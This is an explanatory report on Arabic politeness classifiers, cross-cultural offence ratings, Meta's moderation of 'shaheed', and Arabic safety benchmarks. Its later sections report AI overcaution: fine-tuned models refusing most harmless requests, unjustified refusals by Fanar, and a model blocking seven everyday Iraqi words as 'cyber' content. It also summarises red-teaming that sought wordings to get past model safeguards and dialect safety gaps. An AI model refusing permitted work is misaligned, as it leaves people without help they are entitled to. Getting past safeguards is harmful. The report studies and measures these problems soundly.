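Consider a program that answers "neutral" whatever the text. In the training data that the researchers released for *ADAB*, 3,664 of 4,895 texts are neutral, or 74.85%. If the test texts have the same mix, the program's accuracy is 0.7485. Its precision on the neutral label is also 0.7485, and its recall is 1 because it finds every neutral text. Therefore

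F1 (neutral) = 2 × 0.7485 × 1 / (0.7485 + 1) = 0.8562

It never finds a polite or impolite text, so both of those F1 scores are zero, and

macro-F1 = (0.8562 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.2854

The researchers list exactly these figures, 0.7485 and 0.2854, for Claude with no example and with one, and for Fanar with three examples. In all three runs, every answer evidently counted as "neutral".

Claude may have answered "neutral" each time, but it is hard to believe that it noticed no thanks or insults, then became the best of the general-purpose models after seeing two more examples. A fault in the software that collected the answers seems more likely. Perhaps it recorded "neutral" whenever it couldn't find a label. If so, the two low scores don't show how well Claude understands Arabic manners. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because Claude's 0.7485 is higher than any accuracy score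 DeepSeek achieved.

Three of the researchers had already met a similar failure in 2024, in a smaller study of 500 tweets in MSA. They chose tweets with a positive tone and labelled them polite or neutral. MARBERT called every one of them polite. Its accuracy was 0.54 and its F1 score 0.35, which is what the same arithmetic gives if 54% of the tweets are polite:

(2 × 0.54 / 1.54 + 0) / 2 = 0.35

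The model that failed completely in 2024 leads the ranking in 2026, probably in good part because the collection of labelled texts is larger. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 65% to 71% with seven examples in the prompt but fell back to 66% with twenty, which suggests that more examples don't always help.

The 18 scores in the table above average 0.46, not 0.56. Leaving out the three all-neutral runs, Fanar's other two runs and ALLaM's run with three examples brings the average to 0.56, so the researchers may have done that without mentioning it. Those two Fanar runs and the ALLaM run also have suspiciously round accuracies (0.3000 twice and 0.8000 once), and a test on just ten texts could produce both those accuracies and the macro-F1 scores listed beside them. The 2026 results are therefore very weak evidence about Fanar, and ALLaM's apparent collapse with three examples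 may not be real.

### What each mistake would do to a complaints bot

The researchers also counted how often the models confused one label with another. They describe the figures as shares of all errors, but those for the general-purpose models add up to 123%. The figures make more sense as shares of the texts that truly have a given label. On that reading, the general-purpose models called 48% of the polite texts neutral. Combining the figures, read this way, with the mix of labels in the released data reproduces the average accuracy of all three groups of classifiers to within about one percentage point.

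An operator can use these rates to estimate the results for 1,000 messages with the same mix (749 neutral, 166 polite and 85 impolite).

| Mistake | General-purpose models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Polite read as neutral | 80 (48%) | 40 (24%) |
| Impolite read as neutral | 33 (39%) | 20 (24%) |
| Neutral read as polite | 138 (18%) | 19 (3%) |
| Neutral read as impolite | 45 (6%) | 26 (3%) |
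| Polite and impolite swapped | 28 (11%) | 1 (0.6%) |

The general-purpose models' most common mistake, by number of messages, is to classify a message as courteous when it isn't. If Khalid writes flatly that his parcel is three days late and the model makes this mistake, a bot that treats courteous customers as satisfied might put him at the back of the queue. Failing to recognise courtesy in a message would do less harm. The customer would get ordinary service, though a bot that copies the customer's tone might answer a blessing rather curtly.

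When a classifier mistakes an impolite message for a neutral one, an angry customer stays with a bot that may have caused the anger. Mistaking an insult for a courtesy, or the reverse, is rarer but more embarrassing. The bot might thank a customer who wrote *Allah yakhdhak* ("may God take you"), or end the chat with one who wrote *Allah yihfadhak* ("may God protect you").

False alarms matter most if the bot can end a conversation. At the general-purpose models' error rates, about six in ten messages flagged as impolite would be neutral or polite, compared with about three in ten for the fine-tuned models. A flag should therefore do no more than bring in a human agent, so that a mistake only takes up a few minutes of staff time. Impoliteness should not be the only reason to bring in an agent, since a customer can report a stolen bank card politely.

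These rates are averages over models of very different quality, and a complaints inbox probably contains more angry messages than a set of clothing reviews. An operator would need to measure the rates on its own messages.

The researchers found that in about a third of MARBERT's mistakes involving polite or impolite texts, the model had failed to detect an explicit word. In other cases it took a phrase too literally. It missed the criticism in a text whose writer exclaims *subhan Allah* ("glory be to God") before admitting to being unable to accept someone. It also labelled as neutral a text in which someone who tries to be clever "brings the Eid", a Gulf idiom for making a mess of things.

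Sarcasm causes similar trouble, since *salamat* can be a sincere wish for someone's well-being or a sarcastic "good riddance". The researchers removed all emojis from the texts, which probably made sarcasm harder to detect, because a laughing face may be the only sign that a customer's "thank you for the wonderful service" is a complaint.

### Whose manners the labels record

The two linguists both had doctorates in Arabic linguistics and belonged to the project team. For nine months, each labelled about 100 texts a day separately, then they met by video call to discuss the difficult ones. The researchers measured their agreement on 2,000 texts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

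κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two linguists' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.703. If both used the three labels in the proportions of the whole collection, they would agree by chance on about 55% of texts, and this kappa would mean that they agreed on about 87%. Two specialists with the same training and guidelines therefore differed on roughly one text in eight, and raters from several countries might well have differed more. MARBERT matches the final labels 91% of the time, so it reproduces the linguists' joint judgments very well, but that doesn't show that customers would share them.

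Some of those judgments are open to dispute. One text announces that a sheikh, an imam of the Prophet's Mosque, will lead the prayer for rain the next day, and calls him "His Eminence". The linguists labelled it polite because of the title, so MARBERT's answer of "neutral" counts as a mistake. But the announcement shows no evident effort to be kind to anyone, and Saudi writers would be unlikely to omit a senior cleric's title. Ide would probably call using the title discernment. In another text, a viewer says they wouldn't watch an episode "even if you gave me a million dollars". The researchers consider this boastful and therefore impolite, but other readers might see it as ordinary exaggeration.

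Before the labelling began, the researchers also removed profanity and very explicit insults, critical political content, direct references to public figures and what they call "unacceptable criticism of religious beliefs". They wanted to avoid confusing ideology with rudeness, which is reasonable, but deciding which criticism of religion is unacceptable is itself a judgment about offence, and the labels don't record it. The classifiers were also trained on little of the crudest abuse, which a real complaints bot will certainly receive.

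The cleaning was incomplete. In one remaining text, the writer calls tribal gatherings and songs "foolish acts" that fuel the siege of Qatar. An AdabEval sample describes a commentator as a shoe in the hands of the Egyptian military.

Gulf Arabic and MSA make up most of the collection, and the researchers acknowledge that Egyptian and Maghrebi Arabic are under-represented. The linguists knew several dialects and tried to judge each by its own conventions, but the researchers do not say which countries the linguists come from. Bank customers had no say in the linguists' labels. Even so, the labels are probably a much better guide than those of American raters for a bank in Riyadh, though the advantage is less certain for one in Casablanca.

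The released data give a single label for each text, so nobody else can see where the two linguists disagreed. A company that builds its own collection could ask several customer service agents of different ages and dialects to label a few hundred recent messages separately, and save every answer. It could then train its chatbot to send a human any messages similar to those the agents disagreed on.

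## What people in different countries find offensive

The two linguists who worked on *ADAB* could settle their disagreements over a video call. Companies that build filters for worldwide use may hire hundreds or thousands of raters who never speak to each other, and choose each label by counting their votes. What the filter learns to treat as offensive then depends heavily on where the raters live.

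### How a majority vote removes a judgment

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how rude or hurtful a text is, and many moderation filters contain one. To build a classifier, a company collects comments, often from social media, and asks several raters whether each is offensive. It merges their answers into one label, usually by majority vote or averaging, then trains a model to predict that label from the text alone. The merged label doesn't record the raters' countries, so the model can't learn from it that a comment offends people in one country but not another.

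In an invented example, 100 people from two regions rate a joke about somebody's mother.

| | Raters | Call it offensive | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 70 | 14 (20%) | 56 |
| Region B | 30 | 24 (80%) | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 38 (38%) | 62 |

The joke gets the label "not offensive", although four in five people from region B objected to it. If *w* is the share of raters who come from region B, then

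share who object = 0.2 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w = 0.2 + 0.6w

Suppose 20% of raters in region A and 80% in region B object to a joke. A majority of all raters will object only if more than half of them come from region B. With 30 raters from region A and 70 from region B, 62% would object, and a filter trained on the majority label would learn to block a joke that most people in region A consider harmless.

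Few projects pay 100 people to read one comment. If the company picked five raters at random from this pool, most of them would call the joke offensive about 28% of the time. Similar jokes would get different labels for no visible reason, and anyone checking the data might blame careless raters. Averaging the ratings preserves more information, because the joke scores 0.38 instead of "no". But a text that offends 38% of people in both regions also scores 0.38, and a business in region B would want to treat the two differently.

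### Ratings from 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

The researchers chose comments that were likely to divide people. Half came mainly from texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, and another 40% mentioned a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation. Ordinary customer messages would probably cause less disagreement.

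Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) analyzed the same ratings in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* and report that raters in the Arab region gave the highest scores, averaging 1.19 on what is evidently a scale from 0 to 4. Latin America came next with 1.13. The lowest averages, both 0.80, came from Oceania and from the "Sinosphere" of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender or social status. Half the raters also received a written definition of extremely offensive language. Their answers still differed between regions, though somewhat less, so a company can't rely on clearer instructions to solve the problem.

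The highest and lowest regions differ by 0.39 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which is a real but modest difference.

The Arab sample consisted of 516 people in Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Egyptians averaged more than 1.2, so the raters in the two Gulf countries must have averaged a little less than the regional figure. The researchers recruited people by where they lived and required good English. Most residents of Qatar and the Emirates are foreigners, so the "Arab" average may include many Indians, Filipinos and Europeans. It includes nobody living in Saudi Arabia, Iraq, the Levant or the Maghreb.

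Arab raters were sometimes more lenient than raters elsewhere. In the three examples of strong disagreement that the researchers print, the Arab and North American majorities agreed each time. Both objected to a complaint about transgender athletes, which the Western European and Sinosphere majorities accepted. Neither objected to a taunt at "trumpers" for defending a Christian "child predator", although the majorities in four other regions did. Three examples are weak evidence, and a regional majority could be two people out of three.

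An American company's classifier doesn't necessarily reflect American taste. Davani and colleagues compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. The scores matched the ratings from Latin American and Arab raters most closely, and those from raters in Oceania and the Sinosphere least closely. The researchers suggest that many of the crowd workers who label such data live in poorer countries. The comparison used English comments, so it doesn't show how well Perspective's scores for Arabic would match Arab opinion.

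### What predicts who takes offence

The raters also completed a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of them, Care (sparing others harm) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), partly explained the differences between regions. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for Purity. A country's average on either value had no significant effect. Personal values therefore seem to matter more than the values of one's country.

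Concern for purity probably overlaps with religious feeling, but Davani and colleagues did not compare raters by religion, so their results can't show whether devout Muslims and devout Christians object to the same things.

Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 3% in the Arab region. This is odd because the comments were in English. Perhaps fluent readers notice more easily that they are missing some context, while less fluent readers guess. The researchers dropped the "don't understand" answers but would have kept any guesses, which may make the Arab ratings slightly less reliable.

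*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) looked for differences among countries that share a language. For its CREHate dataset, 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled 1,580 posts as hate or not hate. Five people from each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label. Answers differed significantly by country, race, gender and education, but not by the other characteristics tested.

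All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. Countries disagreed more about posts collected from Australian, British, Singaporean and South African discussions than about posts from an existing, mostly American dataset.

Two of the researchers then read 400 of the disputed posts to find out why raters disagreed. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by raters' opinions on divisive subjects and by swearing. One disputed British post asks whether gay people have cards and adds, "are they sparkly?" The writer could be mocking gay people or somebody else's remark, and a reader who missed the original conversation can't tell which.

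### Differences within a country

People in the same country also disagree with each other, often more than countries differ from one another. *Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual*, a 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues, reported this pattern, and Davani and colleagues found it too. In the Davani study, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Raters in the Arab region scored 0.13 for agreement with each other and 0.11 for agreement with people elsewhere, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

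These figures are a good reason not to guess what offends a customer from the customer's nationality. They are a weaker reason to ignore nationality when hiring raters, because individual differences tend to cancel out in a large group. If *n* people from one country rate a text, the variation in their average that comes from personal strictness shrinks to

39.5 / n

while the 3.6% that comes from their country and region stays the same however many of them there are. The two are equal at about 11 raters. A classifier learns from thousands of texts and often from thousands of people, so one unusually touchy rater hardly affects it, but a pool drawn mostly from one country can.

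The 3.6% also measures only whether people in a place give higher or lower ratings in general. If Egyptians and Germans objected equally often but to different comments, the figure would be zero.

CREHate allows a more direct check because Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five labels for each post, mixing the countries, and compared the groups' majority labels. The mixed groups agreed about 81% of the time, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. Singapore and South Africa, the pair furthest apart, disagreed on 26% of posts, compared with about 19% for two mixed groups. Individual differences and chance could therefore produce most of the disagreement even for this pair. The extra seven points are far too large to be due to chance, but a company that replaced five American raters with five Singaporeans would change fewer labels than the 56.2% figure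 suggests.

None of these five countries is Arab, and all of the posts are in English. The gap could be wider between people who also differ in language and religion, but these data don't measure that.

### Harms that translation misses

Ratings of English comments can't reveal insults that exist only in another language. To include some of these, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) had professional translators adapt 1,000 English prompts from Reddit into 27 other languages for *RTP-LX*. The translators replaced American references with local ones where necessary, but kept many, such as Donald Trump, because readers elsewhere would know them.

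The researchers then added 50 to 100 prompts for most languages. Each had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English and capable of producing an answer that would offend a native speaker. A Thai example asks what role a monarch plays in a country, which is harmless in most places but sensitive in Thailand. The Arabic curse *Allah yakhdhak* would probably qualify too, since it contains no swear word and "God take you" sounds almost gentle in English.

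A list of toxic words caught only about 24% of the toxic prompts, and a smaller share of the culture-specific ones. Ten language models tested in May 2024 did better, but mainly on open insults, violence and sexual content. They did badly on bias and on microaggressions, slights such as "where are you really from?" Llama Guard matched the human labels more often than any other model, but its agreement with them was almost the lowest after correction for chance. Most prompts are toxic in some way but belong to only a few of the eight categories, so a model can score well by repeating common answers, as a program that always answers "neutral" would on *ADAB*.

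The test also included Azure's content filter, probably an earlier version of the one that checks the replies of Asiacell's assistant LAILA. It flagged almost no harmless text, but it covers only four of the eight harms: attacks on social groups, violence, self-harm and sexual content. It doesn't cover insults, so a reply that was merely rude to an Iraqi customer could pass. The dataset comes from Microsoft, which also sells the filter.

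The Arabic part uses the Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi dialects. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, counts 1,050 Arabic prompts, of which only 50 were written from scratch, so less than 5% of the material concerns specifically Arab sensitivities. Three raters labelled each language, and all received the same set of values to consult when in doubt. The shared values make the languages easier to compare but may also remove some of the differences the researchers wanted to capture.

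### Whose side the models take

Lee and colleagues asked several language models whether each CREHate post was hateful. The table shows the percentage of posts for which two of the models matched each country's label.

| | Britain | United States | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.7 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 71.9 |

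GPT-4 agreed most with the Americans and least with the Singaporeans. Asking it whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" slightly lowered its agreement with Singapore's labels, to 73.3%. On posts where all five raters from a country agreed, GPT-4 matched the Americans 95% of the time and the Singaporeans 87%, so unclear labels don't explain the gap. But GPT-3.5 agreed more with the Singaporeans than with the Americans, so not all of OpenAI's models leaned towards American judgments.

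Both models date from 2023. For newer ones, the closest evidence is about manners in general. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares the estimates of four models, including GPT-5, with surveys of how people in different societies judge everyday behaviour. Depending on the model, the correlation across societies between estimates and survey results was below 0.30 in 49% to 66% of scenarios. A correlation of 0.30 means that the estimates account for only about 9% of the variation between societies. The models' estimates matched cultural differences better for behaviour that people object to as vulgar than for behaviour they find inconsiderate. The weaker results for inconsiderate behaviour matter more in customer service, because a bot is more likely to seem inconsiderate than vulgar.

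Models used as judges have a similar weakness. *JuICE* (2026) reports on 1,050 answers that people and models searched for errors, and 7,470 of the errors they found passed a check. The human annotators found a wider range of problems that depended on local context, while the LLM judges focused on explicit language mistakes and factual errors about a culture. When the answers were in a local language, annotators were also more likely to notice an unsuitable tone or register. An LLM judge might therefore approve an Arabic apology that is grammatical but sounds cold.

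Ratings also depend on the judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), models that rated answers about violence agreed with each other least on cultural sensitivity. *Jury Duty* (2026) compares model judges of images with five American and five Chinese experts. Each group was internally consistent, but the two groups differed. The researchers group the models by the developer's country but don't claim that this explains how a model judges, which is sensible given Perspective's scores.

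Arab raters are scarce in this newer work. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) includes the United Arab Emirates, but the researchers checked their LLM judges against just one human annotator per country. The Emirati check covered 50 cultural scenarios and 100 answers to attempts to obtain harmful content. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether current models judge offence more like Arabs or more like Americans. Researchers could run one in English using the D3CODE ratings, but a test in Arabic would need new raters.

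### The Arabic word *shaheed*

Social media companies ran into these problems before chatbot providers did, and the best-documented case concerns the Arabic honorific *shaheed*. The word is usually translated as "martyr" but has several meanings. According to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025), it can refer to people who died honourably or unexpectedly.

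Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a list of organizations and people it considers dangerous, and bans praise for them. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) explains that the company treated *shaheed* as praise when it referred to someone on the list, but allowed it for everyone else. The rule made no exception for news reports, neutral discussion or condemnation, so a journalist who quoted a mourner could lose a post. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, independently reviews the company's moderation decisions. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) states that *shaheed*, used in this way, led to more removals than any other single word.

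Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice in February 2023. In March 2024 the Board called the ban unnecessary and disproportionate, although it accepted that extremists sometimes use the word to glorify killers. It proposed that Meta remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an event on Meta's list. Meta had suggested six signs. After testing the three on real posts, Meta found that they caught the most harmful content without restricting too much other speech, and it accepted the proposal in July 2024.

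The Oversight Board later counted 19.5% more daily posts that used *shaheed* and reached over 50,000 views in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. The new rule probably contributed to the increase, but events in the news may have too. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, and many people would have called them *shaheed*, both in posts that the old rule banned and in posts that it never covered.

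Critics on both sides objected. CyberWell's *Shaheed* describes the ruling as a loosening of the policy on glorifying violence. The digital rights group SMEX welcomed the ruling but called Meta's response vague and complained that the company still would not publish its lists of banned phrases and dangerous organizations.

This problem came from Meta's instructions, not from a majority vote. Meta's rule gave an Arabic word one fixed meaning whenever it referred to certain people. Arab raters would have had to apply that meaning even if they disagreed with it, so hiring raters from the right countries can't correct this kind of mistake.

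### What the review of Meta found

An earlier review looked more broadly at how Meta moderated Arabic content during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. Meta commissioned it from the consultancy BSR (2022) after the Oversight Board recommended an independent examination. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. American terrorism law, which Meta builds into its rules, was another likely reason.

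BSR suggested two possible causes of the wrongful removals. The classifiers may have made more errors in Palestinian Arabic, and some posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. A contractor also mistakenly added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list while copying names from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. People were using the hashtag to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

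The review describes errors in both directions. Meta also left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, and it missed more violations in Hebrew than in Arabic. BSR cautions that nobody knows what the correct rate of removal would have been, and that Meta's data were not good enough to publish in detail.

Meta (2025) counts 16 of the review's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. The most relevant change came in November 2024, when Meta began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no figures. It decided not to prioritize more detailed explanations for users whose posts it removes.

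### How far this applies to chatbots

A chatbot could easily repeat the mistake about *shaheed*. If Maryam asks her bank to close her late brother's account and calls him *al-shaheed*, a filter that associates the word with terrorism might block the message or end the conversation. The bank would then have offended a grieving customer, with less reason than Meta had, because a private request to close an account can't incite a crowd.

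Companies can also send customer service messages to people who know the dialect, but only once a human takes over. Until then, the response depends on how well the model and its filter understand the dialect. A chatbot can at least ask customers what they meant, while a moderator usually has to judge a post as it stands.

The biggest difference is that mistakes are easier to detect on Facebook than in chatbots. Facebook users could see that their posts had disappeared, compare notes and appeal, and the Board could count public posts before and after the change. Blocked chats are private, so outsiders can't count them. Outsiders' information about Meta is limited too, since the company declined the Board's request to publish the accuracy of its classifiers for dangerous organizations in a form that people could compare across languages.

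## Refusals in Arabic, from harmful requests to everyday words

If Maryam forgets the password to her phone account and asks the company's chatbot how to get back in, it should help her. If a stranger asks how to get into Maryam's account, it should refuse. A chatbot can get either case wrong, and Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measure the two mistakes with separate rates:

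B = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

H = harmful requests refused / all harmful requests

A good chatbot refuses few harmless requests (a low B) and most harmful ones (a high H). A test of only harmful requests would give the top score, an H of 100%, to a chatbot that refused every message and so could not help any customers. A chatbot that answered everything would do just as well on a test of only harmless requests. A very high H is a reason to check B. *PowerBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones.

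### Three tests of harmful requests

In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was safe. GPT-4o mini had the highest share of unsafe answers, 4.6%, followed by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2.0% each, Claude 3 Haiku with 1.6%, Fanar with 1.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.6% and Qwen3.6 Plus with 0.2%. The collection includes Syrian, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, among others, but no Gulf or Iraqi Arabic.

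These rates are probably too low. A person relabelled 242 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% of them, and in most of the disagreements GPT-5.2 had been too lenient. But this sample can't show how many of all the answers were unsafe, because it must have contained a far larger share of flagged answers than a random one would. GPT-5.2 had marked only 60 of the 3,500 answers unsafe, so a random sample of 242 would have contained about four of them, too few for 77.7% agreement to give the kappa of 0.44 that Zaghouani and colleagues report.

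*SalamahBench* has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in MSA and in Saudi, Egyptian, Syrian, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. Because the request stays the same, the researchers can measure what changes when a user switches to dialect. They calculate the share of unsafe answers in each of eleven categories of harm and average the categories. Then

Dialect Shift = average in the dialect − average in MSA

Suppose a test has only two categories. In MSA, a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of requests about weapons and 4% of requests about private information, an average of 12%. In Egyptian, the figures are 12% and 8%, an average of 10%. The Dialect Shift is −2 percentage points, so the model looks slightly safer in Egyptian even though it is worse at protecting private information.

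| | Unsafe in MSA | Unsafe in dialect | Dialect Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% | −0.8 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | +1.5 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% | +3.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9% | +2.0 to +4.6 |

The first three models were built for Arabic, and their dialect figures are averages over the five dialects. ALLaM's shift is too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen, a multilingual model, was the safest of the four in MSA but became noticeably less safe in dialect, mainly because it answered more requests that infringe copyright. Its unsafe answers in that category rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%, depending on the dialect.

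The choice of moderation model affects the share of answers flagged as unsafe more than the dialect does. Three moderation models flagged 19.8%, 8.8% and 0.8% of the same Karnak answers as unsafe. On 1,440 answers that people had also labelled, Qwen3Guard, the strictest of the three with Karnak, was right 84.7% of the time. PolyGuard, the most lenient with Karnak, was right 59.0% of the time and caught only 6.7% of the unsafe answers. The table uses Qwen3Guard, the best choice of the three.

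People also recorded the language of those 1,440 answers, and 98.5% were in MSA, whatever the language of the question. The Dialect Shift therefore shows how well a model recognizes a harmful request in dialect, but almost nothing about how it behaves when it writes in dialect. The test can't detect over-refusal because the researchers removed the harmless prompts from two of the collections they used.

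*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Experts tried to get unsafe answers in MSA from seven models, and human raters graded the answers to 801 prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 68% safe answers, followed by ALLaM with 58% and GPT-4o with 54%. Most models failed on about half of the prompts.

The prompts are probably the main reason for the difference. The *ArabicDialectSafety* annotators wrote natural-sounding requests, while the ASAS experts looked for wording that would get past a model's safeguards and recorded whatever worked best. *SalamahBench* mixes the two kinds. The age of the models seems to matter less. Claude 3 Haiku is older than most of the models ASAS tested, which date from early 2025 or before, yet it gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the natural-sounding requests. GPT-4o mini gave unsafe answers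 to 4.6% of them, and it is a smaller version of GPT-4o, which failed on 46% of the ASAS prompts.

The judges account for some of the rest. When Abed and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge, it was right about half the time and caught about 22% of the unsafe answers. If half of the answers were unsafe, a judge that flagged 22% of all answers at random would do equally well. The human raters may also have defined harm more broadly, since a quarter of the ASAS prompts concern Islam and Arab culture.

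An operator should therefore read the ASAS results as a measure of what a determined attacker could get from an early 2025 model. The *ArabicDialectSafety* results are closer to what happens when someone simply asks for something harmful.

ASAS also gives a rough idea of over-refusal. The raters found no good reason for 18.5% of Fanar's refusals, compared with 6.5% of Claude's and 2.9% of those from Command R7B Arabic, a small model for businesses. But the prompts were written to provoke harm, so the rates could be quite different for ordinary questions.

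### What training does to harmless requests

Zbib and colleagues measured how often five small models refused harmful and harmless prompts. They used 12,077 human-written prompts, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, of which 10,823 were harmless. They then trained the models in several ways to see whether they could increase refusals of harmful prompts without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

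Their crudest method was fine-tuning the models on refusals alone. Within ten training steps, ALLaM, Fanar and Llama were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests, and both Qwen models were doing the same by step 30. A test that used only harmful requests would have missed this problem and shown rapid improvement.

They then mixed in helpful answers to harmless questions. In the versions they selected, these made up 95% of the examples (80% for Fanar), and refusals made up the rest. Finally, they applied DPO, the same method used to teach a small model taarof. For harmless requests, they marked a helpful answer as the preferred reply and a refusal as the rejected one. Each cell below gives B, then H.

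| | Before training | After mixed fine-tuning | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 14.0% / 90.0% | no comparable run |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

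Mixed fine-tuning made every model refuse more harmful requests. ALLaM and Fanar, the two built for Arabic, also refused fewer harmless requests, but they had started with the highest rates of refusing them. The other three more than doubled their refusals of harmless requests, even though only one in twenty fine-tuning examples was a refusal.

DPO lowered B in both Qwen models but also lowered H. With Llama, it raised B by another nine points, even though its training pairs rewarded a lower B.

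If 10 of every 10,000 messages to a chatbot were harmful, then at the rates in the table the original Qwen 7B would answer about three of them and refuse about 830 harmless messages. After mixed fine-tuning, it would answer about one harmful message but refuse nearly 1,860 harmless ones. Stopping two more harmful requests would therefore mean refusing about 1,000 more harmless ones. Questions about parcels would trigger far fewer refusals than these prompts did, but the trade-off remains whenever harmful messages are rare. The extra refusals could still be justified if one harmful answer might lead to someone's death.

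The true rates may be worse than those in the table. Qwen3Guard labeled which responses were refusals, and Zbib and colleagues had people check a sample of its labels. In the balanced part of that sample, Qwen3Guard labeled responses to 16.7% of harmless requests and 82.0% of harmful requests as refusals, while people labeled 23.3% and 76.7%.

The researchers also placed Llama Guard 3, a moderation filter that doesn't officially support Arabic, around each model. It cut B for the original Fanar model from 28.8% to 5.4%, but it also lowered H for four of the five fine-tuned models. Both results are puzzling, because a filter that only blocks messages can add refusals but shouldn't remove any. The runs may have differed in some other way, so they are weak evidence about filters.

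Another model translated the harmful training examples into MSA from an English collection, so they reflect that collection's definition of harm. They also did not prepare the models for Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters with digits for some sounds (*3indi mushkila*, "I have a problem"). Even before the training, ALLaM refused 45.0% of harmless Arabizi requests and Llama 49.6%. Fanar refused only 3.3% of them, but it also refused fewer than half of the harmful ones. Mixed fine-tuning raised H in Arabizi for all five models, but none reached 90%.

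GPT-4o mini converted these requests into Arabizi, and human checkers found about a quarter of a sample unnatural or wrong. More than half of the harmless requests also dealt with sensitive subjects. A customer asking about a bill would probably do better than these figures suggest, but the large differences between models are a good reason to include Arabizi in any test before launch.

### Seven Iraqi words

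Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), who belong to a national team developing a language model for the Iraqi prime minister's office, found unexpected over-refusal. Their benchmark, *Mizan* ("the balance"), has 340 questions and tasks in MSA and Iraqi Arabic. They have so far published results for the 190 that a computer can score.

Of the 27 systems they tested, Claude Fable 5 had a perfect score in MSA but did worse than its siblings in Iraqi Arabic. The detailed records showed that it had returned empty replies to seven questions about everyday Iraqi words:

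| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *hassa* | now |
| *khosh* | good |
| *ya m'awwad* | a friendly way of addressing someone |
| *da* | marks an action in progress |
| *chan* | was |
| *jahhal* | children |
| *chaykhana* | tea house |

Each empty reply came with a refusal notice from Anthropic, the model's developer. The notice gave the category as "cyber" and mentioned restrictions on "violative cyber content". The same seven questions failed in three runs. They also failed through both an intermediary service and Anthropic's own interface, so a temporary fault is very unlikely.

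Fable 5 refused nothing in MSA, and the other 26 systems refused nothing at all. Alseelawi and Aljumaily report that six of Fable 5's seven refusals were on the 50 questions about understanding Iraqi dialect, a rate of 12%. The seventh was presumably on a question about general knowledge of Iraq. Over all 190 items, the rate is 3.7%.

The refusals account for the whole gap between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The Iraqi score is the average of three parts with 50 items each, so seven lost items cost

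(7 × 2) / 3 ≈ 4.7 points

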